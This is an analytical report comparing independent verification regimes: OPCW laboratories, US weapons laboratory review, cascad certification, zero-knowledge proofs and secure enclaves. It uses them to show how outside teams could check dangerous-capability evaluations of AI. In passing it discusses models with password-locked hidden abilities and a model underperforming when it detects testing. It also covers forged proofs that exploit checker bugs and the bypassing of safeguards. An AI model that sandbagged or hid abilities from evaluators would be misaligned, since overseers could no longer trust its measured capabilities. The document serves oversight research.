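When inspectors send a sample away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW to examine it. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories, four of them suspended, in 24 countries. Most are defence laboratories, and the list includes sites in Russia, Iran, China, Britain and the United States. The OPCW runs a separate scheme for blood and other biomedical samples.

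To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and at least two As and a B in three consecutive proficiency tests. It must normally take at least one test a year to stay on the list. The OPCW holds about two tests a year, so a new laboratory needs at least a year to qualify.

For each test, one laboratory prepares samples containing chemicals related to weapons, and another helps mark the answers. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) gives participants 15 days to report their findings. They should identify each chemical with at least two techniques, attach all the supporting data and describe their methods in detail.

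The samples in the test that ended in March 2026 contained seven added chemicals. The OPCW (2026) gave an A to 12 of the 25 regular participants, a B to eight, a C to three and a D to two, and listed each laboratory's errors under its name. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B had reported all seven chemicals but supplied too little evidence for one of them. A Hungarian military laboratory also reported all seven but got a D because its data were insufficient for every one. The test therefore measures whether a laboratory can prove its answer to someone else. A laboratory that makes a mistake must explain the cause and the remedy before it can enter the next test.

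A rough calculation shows how hard it is to qualify by luck. Suppose each test has seven chemicals, and a laboratory identifies and documents each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of an A is *a* = *p*^7, and its chance of a B is *b* = 7*p*^6(1 − *p*). Its chance of qualifying in three tests is then

P(three As, or two As and a B) = *a*³ + 3*a*²*b*

A laboratory that gets each chemical right 99% of the time would qualify 98% of the time. With 95% accuracy per chemical, its chance of qualifying falls to 72%, and with 90% accuracy, to 36%. A mediocre laboratory could qualify, but the yearly tests make it unlikely to stay qualified.

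A laboratory that misses a chemical gets a lower grade, but one that reports a chemical that wasn't there fails the whole test. The OPCW (2025) still applied this rule in a recent round. In a test described by the OPCW (2010), three of 22 laboratories failed because of a false positive. The rule makes sense when a false positive could get a country wrongly accused of breaking a treaty. A proficiency test for people who check dangerous-capability evaluations should instead fail a team that misses a planted ability and treat a false alarm more leniently.

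### Split and blind samples

OPCW inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. According to the OPCW, the inspected country keeps one, and the inspectors use two on site and set aside five in case other laboratories need them. A country that disputes the result can test its own portion.

The OPCW also doesn't tell laboratories which sample is the real one. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a designated laboratory receives three unmarked containers, which hold the real sample, a positive control to which the OPCW has added a known chemical, and a blank. If the laboratory misses the chemical in the control or finds something in the blank, the OPCW has reason to distrust its result for the real sample.

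The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a trial of the procedure in early 2003. A laboratory in Singapore prepared the "real" sample, and laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States analysed it. All three identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank and found the same banned or restricted chemical in the real sample. One also reported a second such chemical, which it detected only after heavily concentrating the sample. The exercise took about four weeks, including an overnight delay for bad weather and a three-day wait for airport clearance.

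The extra chemical is a good parallel to elicitation, because the laboratory that did more to the sample found more in it. Chemists can limit the problem by agreeing on the lowest concentration laboratories must report, which in the exercise was 1 to 10 parts per million. A registered minimum of elicitation effort would help AI evaluators in much the same way.

### The Salisbury case

On 4 March 2018, the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in Salisbury, England. British government scientists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Britain says the Soviet Union developed. Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that identification.

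The OPCW's team took blood from all three victims and collected samples from contaminated sites. It split its samples in front of a British expert and gave Britain one portion of each, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). The team also took portions of samples that Britain had collected earlier, so it could check the British analysis. Two designated laboratories tested the environmental samples and two others tested the biomedical ones. The OPCW did not tell member states which laboratories it had chosen.

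Britain's representative told the OPCW's Executive Council that all four laboratories had detected the nerve agent (Wilson (2018), in *OPCW Executive Council meeting*). Three weeks after the full team arrived in Britain, the OPCW published a two-page *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). It confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted its high purity, but the name and structure were given only in a classified report for member states.

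This is a working example of an attestation. A similar statement could confirm that a second team repeated an AI evaluation and got the same result, without revealing the prompts.

The arrangement has two weaknesses that an AI scheme should avoid. First, other countries could see the full report only if Britain agreed. Britain was making the accusation and wanted everyone to see the report, so it was sent out without redactions at Britain's request. A developer with an embarrassing result would have the opposite incentive. Second, Porton Down is itself a designated laboratory. The OPCW presumably didn't ask it to check its own work, but outsiders can't confirm that while the checkers' names are secret. A body that keeps those names secret should at least publish its rules on conflicts of interest.

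The laboratories confirmed what the poison was but did not establish who had used it. Wilson acknowledged that neither the British analysis nor the OPCW's report identified the country or laboratory the poison came from. Britain blamed Russia on the basis of intelligence, Russia's past assassinations and Britain's own view that only Russia had the means and motive.

### States that disputed the result

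Russia objected to the process before the results were in. On 4 April it proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but lost the vote in the Executive Council by 15 to 6, with 17 abstentions, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW* (2018). China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran supported Russia, according to a Reuters report cited by Radio Farda. Because they voted before there was a chemical finding to reject, their votes show only that they wanted a different investigation.

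Russia made a more specific challenge two days after the summary. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly named the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland as one of the four laboratories, and named the nerve agent that the OPCW had kept out of its summary. He also said the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating drug that Western armies had once possessed. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*, a commentary on the dispute, quotes the laboratory's spokesman as replying, "We cannot say or confirm or deny anything." The laboratory's contract with the OPCW required confidentiality.

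The OPCW's director-general gave the explanation four days after Lavrov's speech. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) says that the OPCW's own laboratory had put a chemical used to make BZ in the control sample. Two designated laboratories had correctly reported it. Their results showed that the quality control had worked, but Lavrov had treated them as evidence of a cover-up.

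A public summary that mentioned the planted chemicals from the start would have made this claim harder to sustain. The Spiez laboratory also needed a way to correct a false account of its own work. An AI scheme could let a checker publish a short correction whenever someone misrepresents its findings, with a security reviewer given a few days to remove anything hazardous first. Every member state could ask for the report, and the agent's name stayed confidential for only two days after the summary. This is a reason to show elicitation methods to a few teams rather than to a large group of governments.

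The check did not end the political dispute, and in May 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) was still calling the case a provocation by Western intelligence services. But it seems to have narrowed the dispute, because even Lavrov accepted that the nerve agent was in the samples. Independent checking can probably do little more when one side has decided not to accept the result.

### Review between the US weapons laboratories

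The Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore laboratories design the nuclear part of American warheads, and Sandia designs most of the rest. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Until 1992 they could explode a weapon to see whether a design worked. Since then they have relied much more on computer models, tests of individual parts, and review by colleagues.

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives a detailed outside assessment of peer review at the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Experts with security clearances at Los Alamos and Livermore examine each other's calculations and experiments in depth. In the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, separate teams use different methods on the same problems and compare their results. These experts can see the secrets they are checking,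 unlike foreign inspectors, who would need a technical way to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design.

The National Academies' committee judged the reviews mostly healthy. It could list only a few cases where they had led to a major change of course, including a better understanding of how plutonium ages. The committee thought this was partly because the designers are good and partly because much of the benefit comes before the review starts. Designers who know an expert will question them recheck their work, and they are more likely than the reviewers to spot their own subtle mistakes. AI developers might similarly put more effort into elicitation if they knew a competent outsider would read the logs.

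The National Academies committee also found that, outside the largest reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when a review was needed, who should take part or what to do with the findings. Sandia had useful guidance but brought in too few outside experts, who can notice weaknesses that insiders miss because they are too close to a programme.

Rivalry motivates reviewers to look hard for faults, but it can also damage the review. In the Reliable Replacement Warhead study, teams from the two design laboratories competed to design a new warhead. Their experts could not criticise each other's ideas or answer criticism before the final designs went to the NNSA and potential users. The competition produced inventive designs but left resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the NNSA that remained in 2015. The committee recommended that the NNSA write down its requirements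 and selection criteria before such work begins, which is close to pre-registration. It also wanted competitors to be able to answer technical criticism before anyone outside the NNSA saw the results.

These laboratories are rivals but only partly independent. The same agency pays for both, and they rely on records from the same era of nuclear testing, so they could share a mistaken assumption. Their competence is also getting harder to prove. In 2015, the committee expected the number of staff with hands-on experience of designing or testing nuclear weapons to reach zero in "the next decade or so", which is roughly now.

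### Certifying results from confidential data

Economists often work with tax, income or health records that they can't publish. In France they can use many of these records through CASD, a secure data centre. *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019) argued that a trusted third party could certify that results from such data are reproducible. A non-profit agency called cascad now does this, with funding from French research institutions including the national research centre CNRS and the business school HEC Paris.

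A certification works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher asks for a certificate and hands over the computer code. cascad also wants a full list of files, a description of the data and the exact software versions.
2. The authority that controls the data gives permission for the check.
3. A cascad reviewer enters a secure environment separate from the researcher's and runs the code on the original data.
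4. The reviewer compares the output with the article's tables and figures.

Running the code in a separate environment tests whether the written record is complete, because the code has to work without files or settings that exist only in the researcher's workspace.

CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, a small number for a service launched in 2019. This count doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out how many papers failed or needed repairs first. Researchers also choose whether to apply, so those with untidy code may not. The American Economic Association avoids this self-selection by having a data editor check the materials behind papers in its journals before publication. For papers that use confidential French records, the data editor can ask cascad to do the check, since its reviewers can already access the data.

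These checks are reproductions, not replications. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* explains that cascad applies the same methods to the same data. A study with biased data or a poor statistical model could therefore still get a certificate, as long as rerunning the analysis gives the same numbers.

The equivalent for a dangerous-capability evaluation would be to give a checker every log from a test and have the checker recompute the score. That could expose dropped runs, grading mistakes and departures from a sealed plan. The checker would need a secure room, since the logs may contain hazardous answers, but wouldn't need to run the model. The check would mostly take a few days of a specialist's time. Recomputing the score wouldn't show whether better prompts would have raised it, so someone would still have to repeat the elicitation.

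### How the three systems compare

| | OPCW laboratories | US weapons laboratories | cascad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checkers see | Unmarked portions of a sample | Rival designs, calculations and test data | Code and the original confidential data |
| Independence | OPCW picks the laboratories and hides their names | Separate teams with the same paymaster | Non-profit agency, usually at the researcher's request |
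| Rivalry | Laboratories belong to states that are often hostile to each other | Strong, between the two design laboratories | None |
| Proof of competence | Regular graded tests, published by name | Experience and past results; no nuclear tests since 1992 | Accreditation; the output either matches or doesn't |
| Dissent | Inspectors can attach differing views to a confidential report; laboratories can't speak publicly | Mostly inside classified channels | Certificate covers only whether results reproduce |
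| What the public learns | Sometimes a short summary | General assessments such as the National Academies' study | That a paper has a certificate |
| Main cost | National laboratories, training and transport | Two expert design teams | Staff time and secure computing |

Checkers in all three fields lack a clear right to tell the public that they disagree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may attach differing observations to their report, and the inspected country may add comments, but the report stays confidential. That may be tolerable when governments on both sides of a dispute can read the report. With AI evaluations, the developer and one government institute might be the only readers, leaving a dissenting checker with nobody else to appeal to.

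### Failures that nobody hears about

The National Academies' committee looked for problems that the weapons laboratories' reviews had missed and found no clear examples. This is mildly reassuring, but failures of secret review are much less likely to become public. If both laboratories overlooked the same flaw in a warhead after 1992, no test explosion would have exposed it. Anyone who noticed it later would probably have to report it in secret too.

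The same problem may have made the OPCW's advisers overconfident. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) says that designated laboratories' findings in investigations "will always be scientifically accurate". But the OPCW sometimes suspends designated laboratories for doing badly in its own tests.

The requirement that at least two laboratories analyse each sample is a better reason for confidence. If 3 in 22 laboratories report a false positive, as in the 2010 test, and their errors are independent, two laboratories will both report one about 2% of the time. They will name the same wrong chemical even less often. Decoy samples reduce the risk further.

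Published proficiency tests also partly remedy the selection problem. They show how often the checkers are wrong on samples whose contents are no longer secret, which gives outsiders some idea of how the checkers perform on samples they can't discuss. Without such tests, outsiders can't tell whether a secret reviewer with no known failures is very good or has made mistakes that nobody discovered.

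### What an AI scheme could copy

The blind control is probably the most useful feature to borrow. A government institute could give each checking team three versions of a model without saying which is which: the developer's version, one with a dangerous ability hidden behind a password, as in *The Elicitation Game*, and one trained without the relevant knowledge. It could publish how often each team found the hidden ability. But teams might recognise the altered versions, and the institute would need many trials, since a team that found the ability in all of its first ten trials could still miss it up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence.

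Splitting samples for later checks is easier in AI than in chemistry. Chemical samples can degrade within weeks, whereas an exact copy of a model remains usable as long as someone keeps it and the software that runs it. The third party could hold a copy under the developer's security rules and let a second team test it if a dispute arose months later.

The institute, not the developer, should also choose at least two teams and have them use different methods. In chemistry, agreement between laboratories protects against a false accusation, but one team's confirmed success in finding a dangerous capability should be enough to overturn a reassuring result. If each team misses an ability 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. The figure will be higher if the model underperforms for both teams because it detects that it is being tested.

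Rival developers could in principle check each other's evaluations, as Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work. They have some of the best elicitation skills and good reason to find fault with each other. But they would expose commercial secrets to a competitor, and they might go easy on each other to keep standards low for everyone. Unlike the weapons laboratories, competing companies have no common owner to pay for the reviews and settle disputes. Developers' staff on loan to a government institute might offer some of the benefit with less risk, if they had to stay away from their employer's related work for a time.

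Other features are harder to reproduce for AI. The OPCW has access by treaty, while an evaluator with no legal right to a model needs the developer's consent. Governments pay for most of the chemical laboratories and want them for defence anyway, so the laboratories still exist when the OPCW has no samples to send. A team that checks AI evaluations would need steady funding between disputes, preferably not from the companies it checks.

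Chemistry also changes slowly enough for a qualification to remain meaningful a year later. A molecule has a definite structure, and the OPCW still uses much of the test procedure it adopted in 1997. But AI elicitation methods can improve within months, so a team that was excellent in January may by June miss abilities it could have found with a newer tool. An AI scheme would probably have to test its checkers every few months, using planted abilities they hadn't seen before.

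## Technical methods that prove a claim without revealing its details

Some secrets are too sensitive to show even to a vetted checker, so engineers have tried to replace the checker with a device or a mathematical proof. In the laboratory, arms-control researchers can compare two objects without learning what is inside them. In 2026 Google proved that it had a more efficient quantum attack on a common kind of encryption without publishing the attack. Mathematical proofs are still far too slow for evaluations of the leading AI models. Secure enclaves, protected hardware in which two parties can combine their secrets without seeing each other's, already work for a small commercial model. All of these methods can confirm that a stated computation gave a stated result on a stated model or object, but not that the test was a good one.

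### Information barriers in warhead inspection

Verification under most nuclear treaties so far has covered the dismantling of missiles and bombers, not warheads, according to *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*. If a treaty covered warheads too, inspectors would need to know that an object due for dismantling was a real warhead, not a dummy. Radiation measurements could confirm this, but would also reveal the warhead's design.

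An information barrier is a device that measures the secret object and displays only "pass" or "fail". According to *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)*, it must reveal nothing sensitive, and its display must match the measurement. The host, the country that owns the warheads, fears that a device built by the inspectors would secretly store the measurements. The inspectors fear that a device built by the host has a hidden switch that makes everything pass.

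Both sides can examine the device beforehand, but it is very hard to show that complex electronics contain no hidden switches or leaks. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. Its designers had no reason to sabotage it, because nobody then imagined using it to inspect warheads.

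### Comparing two objects without measuring either

In 2014 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical pens have different colours. Ben hides the pens behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the pens were the same colour, she would be right only half the time, so her chance of getting 20 rounds right by luck would be about one in a million. Ben is then convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which pen is which colour.

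Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the warhead method. Their detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. The bubbles add up over several exposures, so the host can "preload" a detector before the inspection:

1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles each detector should show after a full exposure with nothing in the way, say 1,200.
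2. The host privately preloads each detector with the bubbles that a genuine warhead would prevent. Where the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, the host preloads 700. Where it lets through enough for 900, the host preloads 300.
3. The inspector places an object between the neutron beam and the detectors and runs the full exposure.
4. If the object matches the genuine warhead, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles. If it differs, some detectors show more or fewer.

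A flat reading of 1,200 reveals nothing about the design, because the inspector could have predicted it. The random noise also reveals nothing, because its size depends only on the total (about 35 bubbles either way for a total of 1,200), not on the preload's share of it.

The host could still cheat by preloading some detectors to match a dummy. To prevent this, the host prepares one set of detectors for each object, and the inspector assigns the sets at random. One set goes to a reference warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine. Suppose there are ten objects, and all nine apart from the reference are dummies. The host has prepared nine sets to match the dummies and one to match the reference, so the chance that the reference gets the right set is 1 in 10. If the test also misses 10% of mismatches, the host escapes detection with probability

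1/10 + (9/10 × 0.1) = 0.19

A second independent round reduces this to about 4%. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a reading that isn't flat reveals something about the object.

Philippe and colleagues tested aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead, using a row of seven detectors. The matching object gave a flat reading, and three altered arrangements were unmistakable. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, gave a *P* value of 0.013. The object would fail at a 5% threshold but pass at 1%, so it matters that the protocol requires both sides to agree on the statistical test beforehand.

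The experiment used one viewing angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a related technique can also detect differences in isotopes. Even so, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that nobody has fully worked out the best protocol after decades of research.

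The method checks only whether objects match a reference warhead, so if the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will pass. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a missile or bomber that the inspector picks from those in active service.

### Google's proof of a quantum attack

Programmers can make similar proofs about software. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers. Someone can prove that the program ran correctly and output 5 without revealing whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Similarly, a researcher could prove that an input breaks a piece of software without publishing the input. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues used such a proof to announce a new attack. They say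 that earlier work of this kind seems to have used flaws that someone had already reported.

The attack targets elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. A large enough quantum computer could break it, and the Google team found a way to do so with either 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive basic operation) or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They estimate this would take fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than the previous estimate. In March 2026 they published these figures with a zero-knowledge proof and withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations, because these could help thieves.

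The team published a hash of each secret circuit, along with a program that tests a circuit on about 9,000 random inputs and counts its qubits and gates. The proof shows that this program ran successfully on the circuit with that hash. The test inputs are computed from the circuit, so the team couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs would have less than a 1 in 10^39 chance of passing.

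The proof covers only one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve, so it supports only part of the headline figures. The resources needed for the full attack follow fairly directly from that step, but the number of physical qubits depends on assumptions about future hardware that the proof doesn't cover. An AI developer who proved an evaluation score would face a similar gap between that score and a claim about real danger.

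About two weeks later, Trail of Bits, a security company, published a forged proof of a better circuit that supposedly needed no Toffoli gates, and Google's checking software accepted it. Trail of Bits had exploited two bugs in the program that tests circuits. One let invalid instructions bypass the gate counter, and the other allowed operations that a quantum computer can't perform. Google fixed the program, and the bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claims. Trail of Bits found the bugs because Google had published the program, which is a good reason to make AI developers publish any scoring code that a proof relies on.

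Other researchers matched the secret circuits within about two months. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, described a design with about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer gates. By 26 July, an open contest described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) had produced a circuit that beat both of Google's on both measures:

| Circuit for adding two points | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
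|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 |
| Best in the open contest | 1,151 | 1.3 million |

Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that Schrottenloher worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who found the original improvement, now thinks that proofs that conceal the details are the wrong strategy and that "we should just publish openly." Gidney argues that such proofs draw attention to the problem, let rivals know that a solution exists, and let criminals know whom to threaten for it.

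That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to AI evaluations, where publishing a working elicitation method could help attackers immediately. But the first two objections still apply to an alarming result. Once a developer proves that some prompt gets dangerous help from a model, more people will look for it, and they will know it exists.

### Proofs that a model gave a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can use zero-knowledge proofs to demonstrate that a model achieved a stated score on public inputs without revealing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, then runs the model and proves that each answer came from the committed weights. In a hazardous evaluation, the questions would also have to stay secret, so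 readers could verify the score without knowing the questions.

Proving a computation takes far more work than running it. The largest language model in the figures collected by *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) has 13 billion parameters, and a proof covering 2,048 tokens took just under 15 minutes. Another proof system took 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours. No model AISI tested completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, and proving that many one after another at the same rate would take about 140 years.

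Newer systems are faster but still too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving the outcome of training, takes 41 to 59 seconds to prove a single pass through a language model, using synthetic inputs. Memory is also a limit. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, but one part of a layer needed more than 128 GB at a width of 512. Llama-3 8B is eight times as wide, at 4,096. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it reviewed offered such proofs, and that the overhead for leading models was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable.

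Checking only a sample of the computation is much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. The paper's method commits to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, and the checker examines sampled paths through the network in about 12 milliseconds. However, the checker receives the weights along those paths, so repeated checks would reveal more and more of the model.

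Agent tasks would be harder still because the model uses outside software. A complete proof would also have to cover the target computer system and every tool. If a second AI model marks the answers, the proof has to cover that model too.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave avoids most of this cost because it runs the model normally on protected chips. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe an evaluation that works roughly as follows:

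1. One party rents a machine with protected chips and starts it with software that both sides have agreed on. This party can turn the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. The machine produces a hash of its software, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Both parties check that the hash matches the software they expect.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Both approve the code that will run.
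4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The signed hash, which engineers call an attestation, confirms only which software is running. An independent expert who attests to an evaluation could also judge the elicitation. Each side can hide parts of its code if the enclave limits those parts to operations that can't send data out.

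*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. In place of secret material, the pilot used public stand-ins, GPT-2 (an old open model) and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues also warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about a model.

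Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B in an enclave without graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, since the enclave itself only roughly doubled the price. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. They attribute the gap to the compression and a shorter context. A similar drop in score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would make the model look safer than it is.

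In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models from 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on private prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

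| Method | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion parameters | Just under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| Enclave without a GPU (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | About 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU |
| Enclave with a GPU (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Less than 5% extra computation |

The 5% figure comes from work published in 2023, not from measurements in the pilot, but it is plausible because the enclave does the same calculations as an ordinary machine.

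The guarantee fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators depended on the chip makers not helping Google break into the enclave and on Google not breaking in alone. Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of known attacks on enclaves, including side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. They suggest running the same test on several brands of chip, which makes a result harder to fake but a leak more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one brand to steal the model or the questions.

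Model size is another obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that a GPU enclave couldn't span several GPUs, and the Gemini pilot used a machine with one. The leading models need many GPUs, which would also introduce the timing leaks that the 2024 team warned about. These look like engineering problems that money could solve. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods.

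A sealed test can also make good elicitation harder. In its guidelines, METR tells testers to work through a model's failures, but in the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the evaluator gets back only aggregate results. An evaluator could first tune the elicitation on less sensitive practice questions, with ordinary access, and use the enclave only for the scored run. The enclave could also release the full answers to the evaluator if the developer agrees.

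### Why a genuine score can still mislead

Enclaves could stop a developer from testing one version of a model and selling another. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a public log links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one in the log. If the evaluator had also registered the test's hash beforehand, anyone could confirm that the scored test was the registered one.

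The log doesn't stop a developer from running several tests and publishing only the lowest score, which would still be genuine. An enclave that logged each run before anyone saw the score would prevent this, unless the developer had already tried the tests on its own machines. These methods also don't show that the questions measure anything dangerous, so a specialist still has to read the questions.

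Weak elicitation is the hardest problem, because zero-knowledge proofs are much better at showing that something exists than that it doesn't. Google proved that it had a circuit of a certain size. In the same way, an outside tester could prove, in an enclave, that some prompt gets a dangerous answer from a model, without revealing the prompt. But a developer that reports a reassuring score wants people to believe that no such prompt exists, and it can't prove that from the prompts it tried. Google's proof didn't rule out better circuits, and entrants in the open contest found one within about four months.

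Enclaves may therefore be more useful for widening the search for prompts that elicit a hazardous capability than for certifying a developer's own score. Several teams could each try their best prompts on the same model without receiving its weights or revealing the prompts to the developer. If capable teams all failed to elicit the capability, that would be better evidence of its absence than a perfect proof of one low score.

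## What outside evaluators of frontier models can repeat

Outside teams now test many leading AI models before release, but they mostly run their own tests and seldom repeat the developer's. To repeat a developer's dangerous-capability evaluation, a team needs the right version of the model, permission to send it prompts, and the developer's own prompts, tools and transcripts. Companies have been more willing to give access to their models than to these materials, and clear public examples of a developer handing over everything needed for a repeat are hard to find.

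### Kinds of access

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings and often lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. This view can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each next word. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can then read the chance of a right answer directly instead of estimating it by asking repeatedly. White-box access lets evaluators see and change the model's internal states and train it towards any objective.

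Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, combine these with two other things evaluators need, information and time, to define three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Brief statements about results and elicitation | At least 20 business days |
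| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Detailed description of methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They think AL1 would suit a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 a large jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the results.

Replication often requires a lower access level for the model than for information about the tests. AL1 access to the model is often enough to repeat a test, because it covers versions without safety training and with the filters off. If the developer fine-tuned the model to bring out an ability, the second team must be able to do the same. Only AL3 includes the full reports and transcripts, though. A developer worried about theft of its model could offer a replicator AL1 access to the model and AL3 information about the tests. Charnock and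 colleagues allow companies to give different levels on different dimensions.

### What companies have provided

Charnock and colleagues found that companies have sometimes given outsiders more than black-box access. Some have let them fine-tune models, adjust how the models pick words or see log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards, including known weaknesses. But no outside evaluator seems to have had white-box access to a closed model, and no company seems to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

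No company appears to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as the minimum for most evaluations. Many evaluators got much less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't build new ones or repeat those that failed. But during a longer window, the developer may change the model so much that evaluators end up testing a version it never releases.

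These findings come from public documents, so companies may have given more access in private. Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

### RUSI's map of the security risks

Developers often cite security as a reason to limit access. For RUSI, a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out which kinds of access create which risks. They drew on 39 experts, three workshops in late 2025 and funding from Google. Their matrix sets types of access (six in the summary, but eight rows in the matrix itself) against seven risks:

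- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the agreed period

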